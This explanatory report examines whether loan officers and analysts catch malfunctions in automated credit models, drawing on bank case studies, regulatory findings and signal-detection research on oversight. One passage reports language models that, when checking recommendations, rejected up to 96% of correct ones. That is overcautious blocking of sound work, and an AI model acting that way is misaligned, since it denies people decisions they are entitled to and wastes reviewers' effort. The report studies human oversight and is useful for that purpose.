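# Whether human reviewers can detect malfunctions in AI credit and lending systems

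## How an AI-assisted credit decision is made and where people review it

Credit scoring uses data about a person to estimate how likely they are to fail to repay a loan. A credit model is the statistical or machine-learning system that produces the estimate, and it may also recommend whether to lend. The reviewer, usually a loan officer or credit analyst, sees the model's output on a case and can accept or change it. A reviewer's ability to catch a malfunction depends on the stage at which they review the case and what they see on the screen.

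### One application, from form to decision

Suppose someone applies to a German bank for a €10,000 consumer loan through a website, a branch or an outside adviser. The bank then combines its own records with outside data, according to *Crediting Humans* (2025), a case study by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG). The bank's records show the applicant's income, spending and account history. A credit bureau, which collects payment records from many lenders, supplies a score that reflects missed payments, credit cards and outstanding loans. The bank also keeps documents to support its decision. In the United States, the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a federal supervisor's guidance on credit card lending, lists the signed application, verification of the borrower's identity and evidence of financial capacity.

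The credit model uses the data to estimate the probability of default. A common definition of default is being 90 days or more behind on payments, which VantageScore (2015), an American developer of credit scores, uses in its charts. If the model estimates 12% for this applicant and the bank's cut-off, the highest risk it normally accepts, is 10%, the screen shows a recommendation to refuse. A member of staff either follows the recommendation or departs from it, which is called an override, and the bank records the outcome. Lending to this applicant would be an override, and so would refusing an applicant at 4%.

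The 10% cut-off is a business choice. Banks set their cut-offs to match their appetite for risk, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007). For example, a bank might choose 10% if it earns €600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €5,400 on one that defaults. At a 10% risk of default, it expects to break even (0.90 × 600 − 0.10 × 5,400 = 0). At 12%, it expects to lose €120 per loan (0.88 × 600 − 0.12 × 5,400 = −120). In general, with a gain G and a loss L, lending is profitable as long as the probability of default is below G / (G + L). Real lenders must also account for other costs and rules, but the basic calculation is the same.

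Refusing this applicant may still be a mistake. If the estimate of 12% is sound, 88 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. Refusing one of those 88 is a wrong refusal, and lending to someone who then defaults is a wrong approval. Both happen all the time, even when the model works as its designers intended. A single wrong forecast of this kind is a misprediction, whereas a malfunction is a fault in the model's data, code, logic or upkeep that makes its outputs systematically wrong or unlawful.

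A bank eventually discovers wrong approvals because the borrowers stop paying, but most wrong refusals stay hidden. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the longer German report on the same case study, points out that a bank can check for defaults only among the loans it granted. If the model rates a group of applicants as too risky from the outset, the bank never gets the repayment records it would need to correct that rating.

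### Where the number comes from

The simplest kind of credit model is a points-based scorecard, a table that assigns points to each fact about the applicant and adds them up to give a score. The designers usually derive the points from statistics on past borrowers, but anyone can do the final sum by hand. SCHUFA, the credit bureau that most German banks consult, introduced a score of this kind in March 2026. According to SCHUFA, it runs from 100 to 999 points and adds up twelve criteria. For payment defaults, a person with none on file gets 264 points and a person who has settled one gets 100, according to SCHUFA's description of that criterion. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can now work out their own score. To convert a score into a probability of default, a lender looks up how often past borrowers in the same score band defaulted.

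A machine-learning model is also built from past loans, but a program finds the pattern. The simplest version is logistic regression. The German financial supervisor BaFin counts it as machine learning, and BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) describes it as the typical technique in lending. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get z, and converts z into a probability using p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For the applicant at 12%, z is about −1.99. The cut-off of 10% corresponds to about −2.20. If each open credit card added 0.15 to z, a loan officer who had the weights could see at once that two fewer cards would lower this applicant's probability to roughly 9%, below the cut-off.

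Other machine-learning models are harder to interpret. A decision tree sorts applicants by one question after another (is income below a certain level, was there a missed payment last year), and a tree-based model often adds up the results of hundreds of trees. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that tree-based models were the main type used for credit scoring at 13 banks that European supervisors met in 2025. According to SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, such flexible models often predict better, but it is hard to explain why an applicant got a particular score. None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment. According to the European Central Bank's summary of the same meetings, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none reported using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to score credit, and the banks gave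 development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons.

Banks also buy scores from credit bureaus. A bureau assigns each person to a statistical group whose members had similar records in the past, as SCHUFA describes its own method, and sells the resulting score to lenders. The score may come from a scorecard or a more complex model, but in either case the bank did not build it. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reports that between March and May 2026, advice centres heard from consumers whose scores fell, in some cases sharply, when SCHUFA switched formulas, although they could see no change in their own behaviour. A loan officer who receives only the new score can't tell whether the person or the formula changed.

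Banks often use several of these methods at once. One Dutch bank assessed mortgages using a logistic regression with about ten variables alongside older business rules. Another bank added a model of customers' transactions to its traditional system and had fewer defaults with the two combined. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) describe both cases in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, a study based on interviews at three banks and two supervisory authorities.

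Who built the model also matters legally. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as a body that uses an AI system under its authority. When a bank buys a finished model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use, under its own name, is both. Most of the banks in the ECB workshops had built their credit-scoring systems in-house. Logistic regression is one of the most common techniques in credit scoring, but Singh and colleagues note that supervisors do not yet know whether it counts as AI under the Act.

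### Three ways to place a person

In the first arrangement, the system decides alone. BaFin found that some German lenders do this with instalment loans. Employees mostly get involved only when the customer is new, and then they document the rating, confirm the terms and enter them in the contract. This is clerical work and hardly counts as review. The applicant at 12% is refused within minutes, without anyone at the bank reading the file.

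In the second category, the system recommends and a person decides. BaFin found no fully automated lending for house building or purchase. Even where a bank sends an offer within minutes of an online application, its employees check the data and the value of the property. Corporate loans above a certain size need a second vote, and staff must record their own risk assessment. The banks in the ECB workshops also put most of their credit scoring in this category, except for small retail loans.

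In the third arrangement, a person reviews only the borderline or disputed cases. The bank replaces the single cut-off with two. It might approve everyone below 8%, refuse everyone above 15% and pass the rest to an analyst. The applicant at 12% now gets a human review, but an applicant at 20% gets one only if they complain or someone at the branch notices their case.

Bankers and regulators use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different jobs. At some of the banks in the ECB workshops, the human only explained decisions that had already been made to customers who asked, and so was poorly placed to stop a bad one. The workshops covered a small sample of banks, and the supervisors did not assess the banks' accounts of their practices.

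### What the reviewers see

The HIIG case study gives the closest view of the people involved. Its team interviewed 19 experts in 13 sessions about German consumer loans of up to roughly €1 million. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs from management to advice, audit and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, researchers and people from Schufa and BaFin. The lending process they described mixes the second and third arrangements. The bank's system shows a green light for approve, red for refuse and yellow for unclear.

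Front-desk advisers meet the customer, help with the form, and pass on the result. Their help matters because applicants' own input errors often cause applications to fail. Züger and colleagues found that advisers have effectively no discretion when the light is green or red. When it is yellow, they can add a recommendation, but it does not bind the analyst who takes over. Advisers are allowed to look up the credit score behind the light, but the software does not show it by default, and interviewees said that advisers seldom check it. An application with a red light is reviewed again at a higher level only if the adviser notices something exceptional or the customer expressly asks.

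Risk analysts handle the yellow cases and are in a much stronger position. They see the automated rating along with everything else the bank holds on the customer, and they seem quite free to disregard the rating. A credit risk expert told the researchers that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating, or refuse one despite a good rating, if there are reasons to. Analysts typically decide one or two cases a day, which leaves them time to check whether the information is consistent.

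Interviewees were proudest of overriding the system for people whose circumstances didn't fit the standard form. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the system registered him as having no income. In another case, a bank financed a home for parents on parental leave after an employee said to process the application by hand. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and treat it as a separate role. Human judgment could also work against applicants. The same adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department had turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once had a default in that line of trade.

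It is less clear whether these people understand the system they are supposed to check. Managers told the researchers that the traffic light runs on fixed rules and involves no machine learning. Staff who used it every day called it AI, and one adviser thought it was probably AI but wasn't sure. The managers' account is hard to reconcile with BaFin's finding that logistic regression is typical. The difference may be partly in what people call these systems, and fixed rules can also use a statistical score as an input. The Dutch bank whose mortgage model also used traffic-light colours deliberately withheld the model's detailed workings from the employees who used it so that they could not game it, Kuiper and colleagues report. That is a sensible precaution against staff adjusting the inputs until the light turns green, but it also deprives them of much of the information they would need to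 recognise a fault.

The HIIG study reports its limits. It drew on few interviews, and practice at other banks may differ. It also relies on what people said about their work. Nobody counted overrides or compared them with loan outcomes, so the study can't show whether the analysts' judgment was good.

The traffic light determines who reviews each case. Yellow sends a case to an analyst when the system's result is unclear. Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of escalation as good practice, and it probably is for hard cases, but a broken model can produce a result that is clear and wrong. Suppose a fault in the data raises the applicant's estimated risk from 12% to 30%. The light changes from yellow to red, and the case goes to an adviser who sees only a colour and has no authority to change it, instead of an analyst who has the full file and half a day to review it. The adviser might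 still save the application, because they have met the customer and may sense that something is wrong. A fault that wrongly turned the light green would be even less likely to be caught, because a customer who has just got the loan has little reason to object.

Lawmakers still rely on these people. Under the AI Act, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is a high-risk use. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, according to JD Supra's legal commentary *Zooming in on AI*. They are expected to notice when the system fails. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" when an operator misses a malfunction through poor monitoring, and *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021) traces it back to research on pilots and air traffic controllers. Researchers can test whether loan officers and analysts do any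 better.

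## What counts as a malfunction in a credit model

Testing whether loan officers catch malfunctions requires a way to tell a malfunction from bad luck. Suppose a bank lends to 20 people and the model puts each one's risk of default at 5%. If the model is sound, the bank should expect one default, so one default is no sign of a fault. Three defaults might well lead the loan officer who handled those borrowers to stop trusting the model, but they would be weak evidence of a malfunction, because about one in every 13 such groups would have three or more defaults even if the model were sound.

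Larger groups of borrowers are more informative. Among 1,000 borrowers who each have a 5% chance of default, the bank should expect 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. Anything from 36 to 64 is unremarkable, while 80 is more than four standard deviations too high. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently of each other, but in practice a single factory closure can push dozens of them into default in the same month. So the bank could conclude from 80 defaults that its forecasts had gone wrong, but it would still have to investigate the cause.

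A malfunction makes a model's outputs systematically wrong or unlawful, so the same fault will produce the same kind of error in the next similar case. For example, a malfunction occurs if the bank's software drops the last digit of every income it imports. If an applicant mistypes an income of €3,200 as €320, the result will also be wrong, but the model is working properly and an adviser can fix the error by correcting the form.

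A broken model can also be right about someone by accident. A person who gets a loan only because of a software error may repay every instalment. Whether a model has malfunctioned therefore depends on how it produced the output, and repayment records are only evidence of how it did so.

### Kinds of fault and the traces they leave

Reviewers have the best chance of detecting a malfunction when the input data is wrong, because something else in the same file may contradict it. In March 2022, a coding error at Equifax, a nationwide American credit bureau, duplicated certain disputed debts in 46,400 people's files, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) in its settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator. A loan officer reading one of these files could have noticed the repeated debt. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, recorded about 190 living mortgage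 borrowers as dead and therefore failed to offer them easier loan terms between 2013 and 2018, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). A phone call would have exposed the mistake, but these offers did not require an application, so staff may have had no occasion to open the files. Across many files, bad data can produce patterns that no real population would, such as thousands of incomes of exactly zero.

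A coding or calculation error can produce a wrong result even when every fact in the file is right. Unless the result is obviously absurd, a reviewer can catch the error in a single file only by redoing the calculation. This takes a few minutes for a scorecard with twelve criteria. For a logistic regression, the reviewer needs the weights, which the bank may withhold. Nobody can redo the calculation by hand for a model with hundreds of trees. Across many files, the scores may jump on the day new code goes live, which gives the bank a date to investigate.

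Flawed decision logic means the code does what its designers intended, but they chose a bad rule. The German system that registered a man with a large severance payment as having no income may be an example. His adviser could see from his case alone that the result made no sense, but probably put it down to an unusual customer rather than a faulty rule. To find the rule, someone would have to collect the overrides and notice how many concerned severance payments.

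A model goes stale when the applicants or the economy change and the bank does not update it. Suppose a bank built its model on loans from years of low interest rates. Rates then rise, and applicants with a predicted default risk of 5% now default at a rate of 8%. Each file still looks fine because its facts and arithmetic are correct. An experienced analyst may sense that the model has become too generous, but from knowledge of the economy rather than from the file. Across 1,000 such files, the bank will see 80 defaults instead of 50, but only after a delay, since a borrower who takes out a loan in January and misses the first payment in February is not 90 days behind until May. Statistical tests for drift can give an earlier warning by comparing current applicants with the people in the model's original data.

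Whether a model is stale also depends on what the bank could have known. A forecast made the week before a factory closes is not a malfunction, even if the borrower worked there. If the bank still relies on the same forecasts a year later, it has failed to maintain the model.

Unlawful discrimination can be the hardest fault to see in a single file. A reviewer can see it there if the model uses a protected characteristic such as sex directly and the screen lists the inputs. But if the model uses something correlated with that characteristic, such as a postcode, the reason given for a refusal looks ordinary. A reviewer who can rerun the model could change only the applicant's sex and see whether the result changes, but this would miss the effect of the postcode. Discrimination is easier to see by comparing many files, because people from two groups get different scores despite having the same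 repayment record.

### Equifax's credit scores

Regulators and companies have documented three failures in enough detail to test these categories. None of their accounts establishes whether loan officers or other staff handled the affected cases, so the failures aren't evidence that reviewers missed anything. They are better evidence of how long a fault can last and who finds it.

The shortest malfunction began on 17 March 2022, when Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. The CFPB found that the company had put test code into live use. Some scores depend on how long ago something happened, and the server began measuring that time from a fixed date instead of the current date. The CFPB did not give the fixed date, so this example uses an invented one, 1 January 2022. Suppose a score penalises anyone who has missed a payment in the past 24 months. Someone who missed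 one on 1 February 2020 and applies for a loan on 1 April 2022 should not be penalised, because 26 months have passed. The server would count only 23 months and apply the penalty.

The error lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, and 139,000 of them lost 25 or more. Equifax had earlier estimated that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. The two figures are compatible if the earlier one also counts scores that rose. The number of loan decisions that changed is less clear. Equifax initially concluded that only a small number of people may have received a different decision, while the CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

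A lender's staff had little chance of spotting this malfunction in a single file. Equifax (2022) said that the information in people's credit reports did not change. A loan officer could have checked the whole report against the applicant's documents and found no errors, even if the score was 15 points too low.

A letter to Equifax on the U.S. Senate's website refers to a big bank where 18% of applicants had scores that were wrong by an average of 8 points. Even if all of those errors had gone in the same direction, the average score of all the bank's applicants would have moved by only about 1.4 points (0.18 × 8), so the errors would have been hard to see even across many files.

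Equifax was better placed to detect the error because it could run the same files through the correct code. It discovered the error in March 2022, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024). If so, the error continued for at least six more days, since Equifax dates the fix to 6 April and the CFPB to 8 April. Lenders had to wait for Equifax to tell them. The company was warning them of possible errors by 27 May, according to a trade report cited in the Senate letter.

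This was a coding error for Equifax, but for a lender that bought the scores it was wrong input data that nothing else in the file contradicted. The scoring formulas, including those of FICO, a leading American developer of credit scores, worked as designed, but on wrong inputs.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

A software error at Wells Fargo lasted more than seven years. The bank used the software to determine which homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages qualified for a loan modification, a change in terms that lets them afford to keep paying. Its formulas overstated the attorneys' fees for foreclosure, the process by which a bank takes the home, so the tool wrongly rejected some homeowners. The bank did not charge borrowers these fees, according to HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications*.

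A simplified example shows why such an error is hard to notice. Suppose the limit for debt plus fees is $200,000. A borrower who owes $197,000 and has $2,000 in fees qualifies, but if the tool enters the fees as $4,000, the same borrower doesn't. A borrower who owes $150,000 qualifies either way, so the wrong fee doesn't change the decision. A reviewer looking at a single file would have to compare the tool's figure with the attorney's bill to see the fault. Across many files, the bank could compare the total fees in the tool with the total it had paid.

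The CFPB found that Wells Fargo became aware of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it was not affecting borrowers' chances of a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway. In March 2018, more than four years after learning of the problem, the bank determined that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications.

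In August 2018 Wells Fargo disclosed that it had wrongly denied about 625 customers in a period that ended in October 2015. In November it raised the number to 870 and extended the period to April 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that about 545 of the 870 had lost their homes to foreclosure. In a securities filing quoted in Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, the bank said an internal review had found the error. By 2022 the CFPB counted about 3,200 mortgage accounts and $77.2 million in compensation, or roughly $24,000 per account. Its count included all "incorrect loss-mitigation outcomes", which may cover more than the denials in the bank's earlier figures.

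### Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator

A single file could have been enough to reveal the fault in an automated system that Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced in July 2011 for personal overdrafts, which let customers spend more than their accounts hold. The system's serviceability calculator used customers' income and expenses to estimate what they could afford to repay. For some applicants, it entered $0 for housing costs instead of the amount they had declared, and replaced their living expenses with a benchmark that was sometimes much lower. *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016), an announcement by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates consumer credit, describes these errors.

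By September 2015 the bank had approved 9,577 people whom it would otherwise have declined, and had given another 1,152 a higher limit than it should have. Some of them had declared expenses greater than their income. Some may have repaid in full, but their cases still count as malfunctions because the bank lent to them without counting their rent.

An applicant who earns $3,000 a month and declares $1,500 in rent and $1,700 in other expenses is $200 short every month. With rent at $0 and a benchmark of $1,200 for everything else, the calculator shows $1,800 to spare. Anyone could have spotted the problem by comparing the application with the calculation, but not by looking only at the result. Even the $0 might not have raised suspicion, because some people live rent-free with their parents. A short program that compared declared housing costs with those in the calculation should have picked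 out the affected files.

Clive van Horen, an executive at the bank, told a public inquiry in 2018 that the bank had controls it would normally expect to identify such errors, but that they did not detect this one until 2015. The Mandurah Mail reported that the fix then took 17 days. Rapid growth may have helped hide the fault. *Royal Commission* (The New Daily, 2018) reports that the number of overdraft customers rose from 120,000 in 2011 to 550,000 three years later, and Commonwealth Bank (2016) reports that the error affected fewer than 2% of overdraft customers.

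The bank identified the error in an internal review and reported it to ASIC after the regulator had carried out surveillance. ASIC did not say whether its surveillance prompted the review. North, a financial analyst, writes in the blog post *System Alert* that consumer advocates raised questions before the bank realised there was a problem. Neither ASIC's announcement nor the bank's statement mentions this, so the post is weak evidence that outsiders noticed first.

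### Accurate overall, wrong for one group

A model can be accurate across the whole loan book and still misestimate the risk of a group within it. Suppose a model gives 10,000 borrowers an estimated risk of 8%, and 800 of them default, as forecast. Only 40 of the 1,000 recent immigrants among them default, so the immigrants' real risk is 4%, half the estimate, while the other 9,000 borrowers default at a rate of about 8.4%. If the model also overestimates risk twofold for immigrants who are more likely to default, it will give one with a real risk of 6% an estimate of 12%. A bank with a cut-off of 10% will then refuse this applicant, whom it would have accepted if the estimate had been correct.

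A credit model is malfunctioning if it is wrong in the same direction about a whole class of people. The cause may be in the data. For example, the credit bureau may have no record of loans that immigrants repaid abroad, which could lead the model to overestimate their risk. A loan officer reviewing one such file would see a short credit history and a high risk estimate, which are consistent with each other.

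The definition of a group needs some limit, however. Anyone who divides borrowers finely enough will find a street or an occupation where the model did badly by chance. The gap should be too large for chance to explain and should appear again in new loans.

A model can also forecast well for everyone and still be unlawful. Suppose single people in some market default more often than married people, and the model uses marital status to improve its forecasts. Where the law forbids lenders to consider marital status, the model malfunctions whenever it does so, even when the score is accurate.

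### Built to a bad specification

Engineers often test software against a specification, a written description of what it should do. By that standard, a model that follows a bad specification is working. ASIC attributed the fault in Commonwealth Bank's calculator to a programming error, while North reports that the bank called the system "doomed to fail" because of bad design. If the specification had told the programmers to enter housing costs as $0, the calculator would have passed its tests, and the same customers would still have got overdrafts they couldn't afford. It makes more sense to judge a model by whether it does its job within the law, and to count errors in the specification as faults too.

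Under this broader standard, people may call any policy they dislike a malfunction. A bank that refuses everyone above a 10% predicted risk of default turns away many people who would have repaid, but it chose that cut-off knowing this and can give its reasons. It's hard to imagine anyone at Commonwealth Bank defending a rent of $0 for a customer who had declared $1,500. A reasonable test is whether the bank could lawfully defend the rule if it knew all its effects.

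Whether a rule counts as a malfunction can depend on what happens to the case next. A bank could defend a rule that ignores one-off payments such as severance if it sends applicants with such payments to an analyst who can read the whole file. The rule is much harder to defend if it turns the light red and the customer's adviser has no power to change the result.

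## What it means for a reviewer to detect a malfunction

A bank cannot tell from accuracy alone whether its reviewers catch malfunctions. Suppose a malfunction affects 30 out of 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 is 97% accurate but detects none of the faults. A second reviewer, who challenges 18 of the faulty recommendations and 97 of the sound ones, finds more than half of the faults but is only 89.1% accurate. A third, who challenges just 6 faulty recommendations and 85 sound ones, is also 89.1% accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises studies of AI-assisted decisions on similar grounds, because equal accuracy can hide differences in how much evidence people demand before they act.

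The override rate is no better. If every challenge leads to an override, the reviewer who made 115 challenges has an override rate of 11.5%. Someone who picked 115 files at random would have the same rate and would catch three or four faults by luck. Many overrides also have nothing to do with faults. An analyst might lend to the applicant at 12% because the applicant has just signed a permanent employment contract that the model had no data on. Even if the loan turns out well, the analyst hasn't detected a malfunction, because there wasn't one.

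### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Detecting malfunctions means challenging a larger share of faulty outputs than of sound ones. Measuring this requires both the hit rate H, which is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer challenges, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share of sound outputs the reviewer challenges. A reviewer who challenges 18 of 30 faulty outputs and 97 of 970 sound ones has an H of 60% and an FA of 10%.

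A high hit rate means little on its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check recommendations for planted errors. Together the models caught more than 99% of the errors, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. This rose to 96% when the recommendations came with a more detailed account of how they had been checked. An overcautious loan officer could get a similar result by querying almost every recommendation.

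Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying human oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise. In this theory, each file makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Faulty files usually cause more suspicion than sound ones, but the levels of suspicion for the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer challenges any file that causes suspicion above a personal threshold.

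Two quantities describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

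c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. For the reviewer in the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to challenge files. A reviewer who challenges files at random has a d′ of zero, because H and FA are equal.

The distinction between d′ and c matters because a bank can raise the hit rate just by telling its staff to be more suspicious, which lowers c and also raises false alarms. To raise d′, the bank has to make faulty files look more different from sound ones, for instance by showing the reviewer the inputs to the calculation instead of a traffic-light rating. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count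 hits.

These numbers are hard to get for an individual reviewer. The German analysts who handle one or two cases a day might each see 300 files a year. If 3% were faulty, that would be nine files, and an analyst with a true hit rate of 60% could easily catch from three to eight of them. If the analyst caught all nine, H would be 100% and z(H) would be infinite. Peh and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case to the hits and one to the total, which gives 9.5 out of 10, or 95%. The bank also has to know which files were faulty, and it usually doesn't unless it planted the faults or has since discovered the malfunction.

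### When faults are rare

Only about 16% of the example reviewer's challenges are right (18 of 115), despite a respectable d′ of 1.5, because sound files outnumber faulty ones by 32 to 1. The table shows results for the same reviewer, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, as faults become rarer.

| Faulty outputs per 10,000 | Hits | False alarms | Share of challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
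| 300 | 180 | 970 | 16% |
| 30 | 18 | 997 | 1.8% |
| 3 | about 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

At 30 faults per 10,000, the reviewer makes about 55 mistaken challenges for every correct one. Colleagues will probably get tired of the challenges, and the reviewer may start to keep quiet.

Not challenging a suspected fault may even make financial sense. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the best threshold as the one that maximises the expected payoff, which depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a challenge takes €40 of staff time and catching a fault saves €1,000. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, the most profitable threshold gives a hit rate of about 72% if 3% of outputs are faulty, but only about 17% if 0.3% are. At the lower fault rate, the reviewer is just as able to tell faulty outputs from sound ones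 but misses about five in six faults, because the extra challenges needed to catch more would cost the bank more than they saved.

However, this calculation assumes that each fault affects only one file. A malfunction will recur in the next similar file, so catching it the first time may save the bank far more than €1,000 if it leads the bank to fix the model. Reviewers should therefore be more willing to challenge the system than the savings on a single file would justify.

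People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, even though they knew the percentage. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

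A majority vote led to more misses. If each person independently catches 48.9% of the targets, a majority of three catches only 48.4%, because voting amplifies whatever most people do, and here most people missed the target. A bank would do better to let either of two reviewers stop a case. With the same miss rate, the two would catch 74% of targets between them (1 − 0.511²) if their misses were independent. But their false alarms would also add up, and two colleagues looking at the same screen will tend to miss the same things.

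Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform, mixing test images that gave feedback into real work in which 20% of the cells were cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work when half of the test images were cancerous than when 20% were. A bank could imitate this by planting files with known faults among its analysts' cases. This would help only with faults that leave a trace in the file. A careful reviewer can see a cancerous cell in an image, but the Equifax error changed scores without changing anything else in people's credit reports.

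Attention can also fade over a shift, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) examine it using signal detection theory, since a falling hit rate could come from lower sensitivity (being less able to tell signal from noise) or a stricter criterion (needing more evidence before reporting a signal). The decrement is probably a bigger problem for staff who confirm dozens of automated results a day than for an analyst who has half a day per file.

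### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated recommendation. It can lower sensitivity, because a reviewer may not read the file properly when the system has already given an answer. It can also raise the criterion, because a reviewer who reads the file and sees the problem may still decide that the system is probably right. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that automation bias is hard to combat because technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute to it.

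*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the second mechanism unusually well in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so anyone could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in another. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave grades an estimated 0.3 points further from the fair one, which made the gap 22% larger. When the proposed grade was too generous, its stated source made no significant difference.

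A harsh grade resembles a wrongly refused loan, so the result is worrying for loan applicants. It is only suggestive, though. Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey, with no real student affected, and teachers who thought the grade came from a colleague also left it about 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. Much of the problem may be that people stick close to any number they are shown.

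Reviewers may correct large errors less often than small ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, monitors checked an algorithm's estimates of how well people had performed. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with small errors but only 60% of those with large errors, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth. They also made smaller adjustments to the large errors, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the small ones. This is less surprising given that the monitors could not see how people had actually performed. An estimate that is far from the truth may still look ordinary, as when a credit model gives a reliable borrower a 30% risk of default.

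Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. An averse reviewer will catch some faults by challenging many outputs, but is no better at telling which outputs are faulty. The reviewer may be overconfident rather than distrustful of the machine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge, with the help of an AI's probability estimates, whether statements were true. The participants gave the AI too little weight, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own judgment. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it.

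The same person can show both tendencies, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad will reject some of the good and accept some of the bad. Trust may also change with recent experience. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work, some of which contained hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a reviewer who has just caught an absurd result might be alert for the next file and not for the one after it.

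### Less effort as the system improves

Careful checking takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when the system is better. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), an early test of this idea, starts with a simple model in which a worker can either follow the machine or make the effort to find the right answer for certain. Suppose the effort is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a right decision. If the machine has a 15% chance of being wrong about a case, checking is worthwhile, and the worker gets it right. If the chance is 8%, checking isn't worth the effort, so the worker accepts the answer and the 8% of errors go through. The better machine therefore leads to worse decisions. But this result assumes that checking always works, which is untrue of many credit faults.

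Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select candidates with strong mathematical ability. He had real test results for the people behind the applications, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters got no AI advice. Others got advice that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and he told them how accurate their advice was. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications so that they could get used to the task and the tool, and he analysed their decisions on the other 32.

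Recruiters with the 85% tool followed it about 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those with the 75% tool. Recruiters with the worse tool spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the better tool or no tool spent about 20. The extra effort seems to have helped a little. On a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, recruiters with the worse tool scored about 0.2 points higher (p ≈ 0.05). But when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions, the difference was about one percentage point and could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.5).

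The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort when they think the machine is better, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse. Recruiters using the tool that was 85% accurate were right only about 74% of the time. They were attentive enough to override the tool, but too many of their overrides were wrong, so they would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations.

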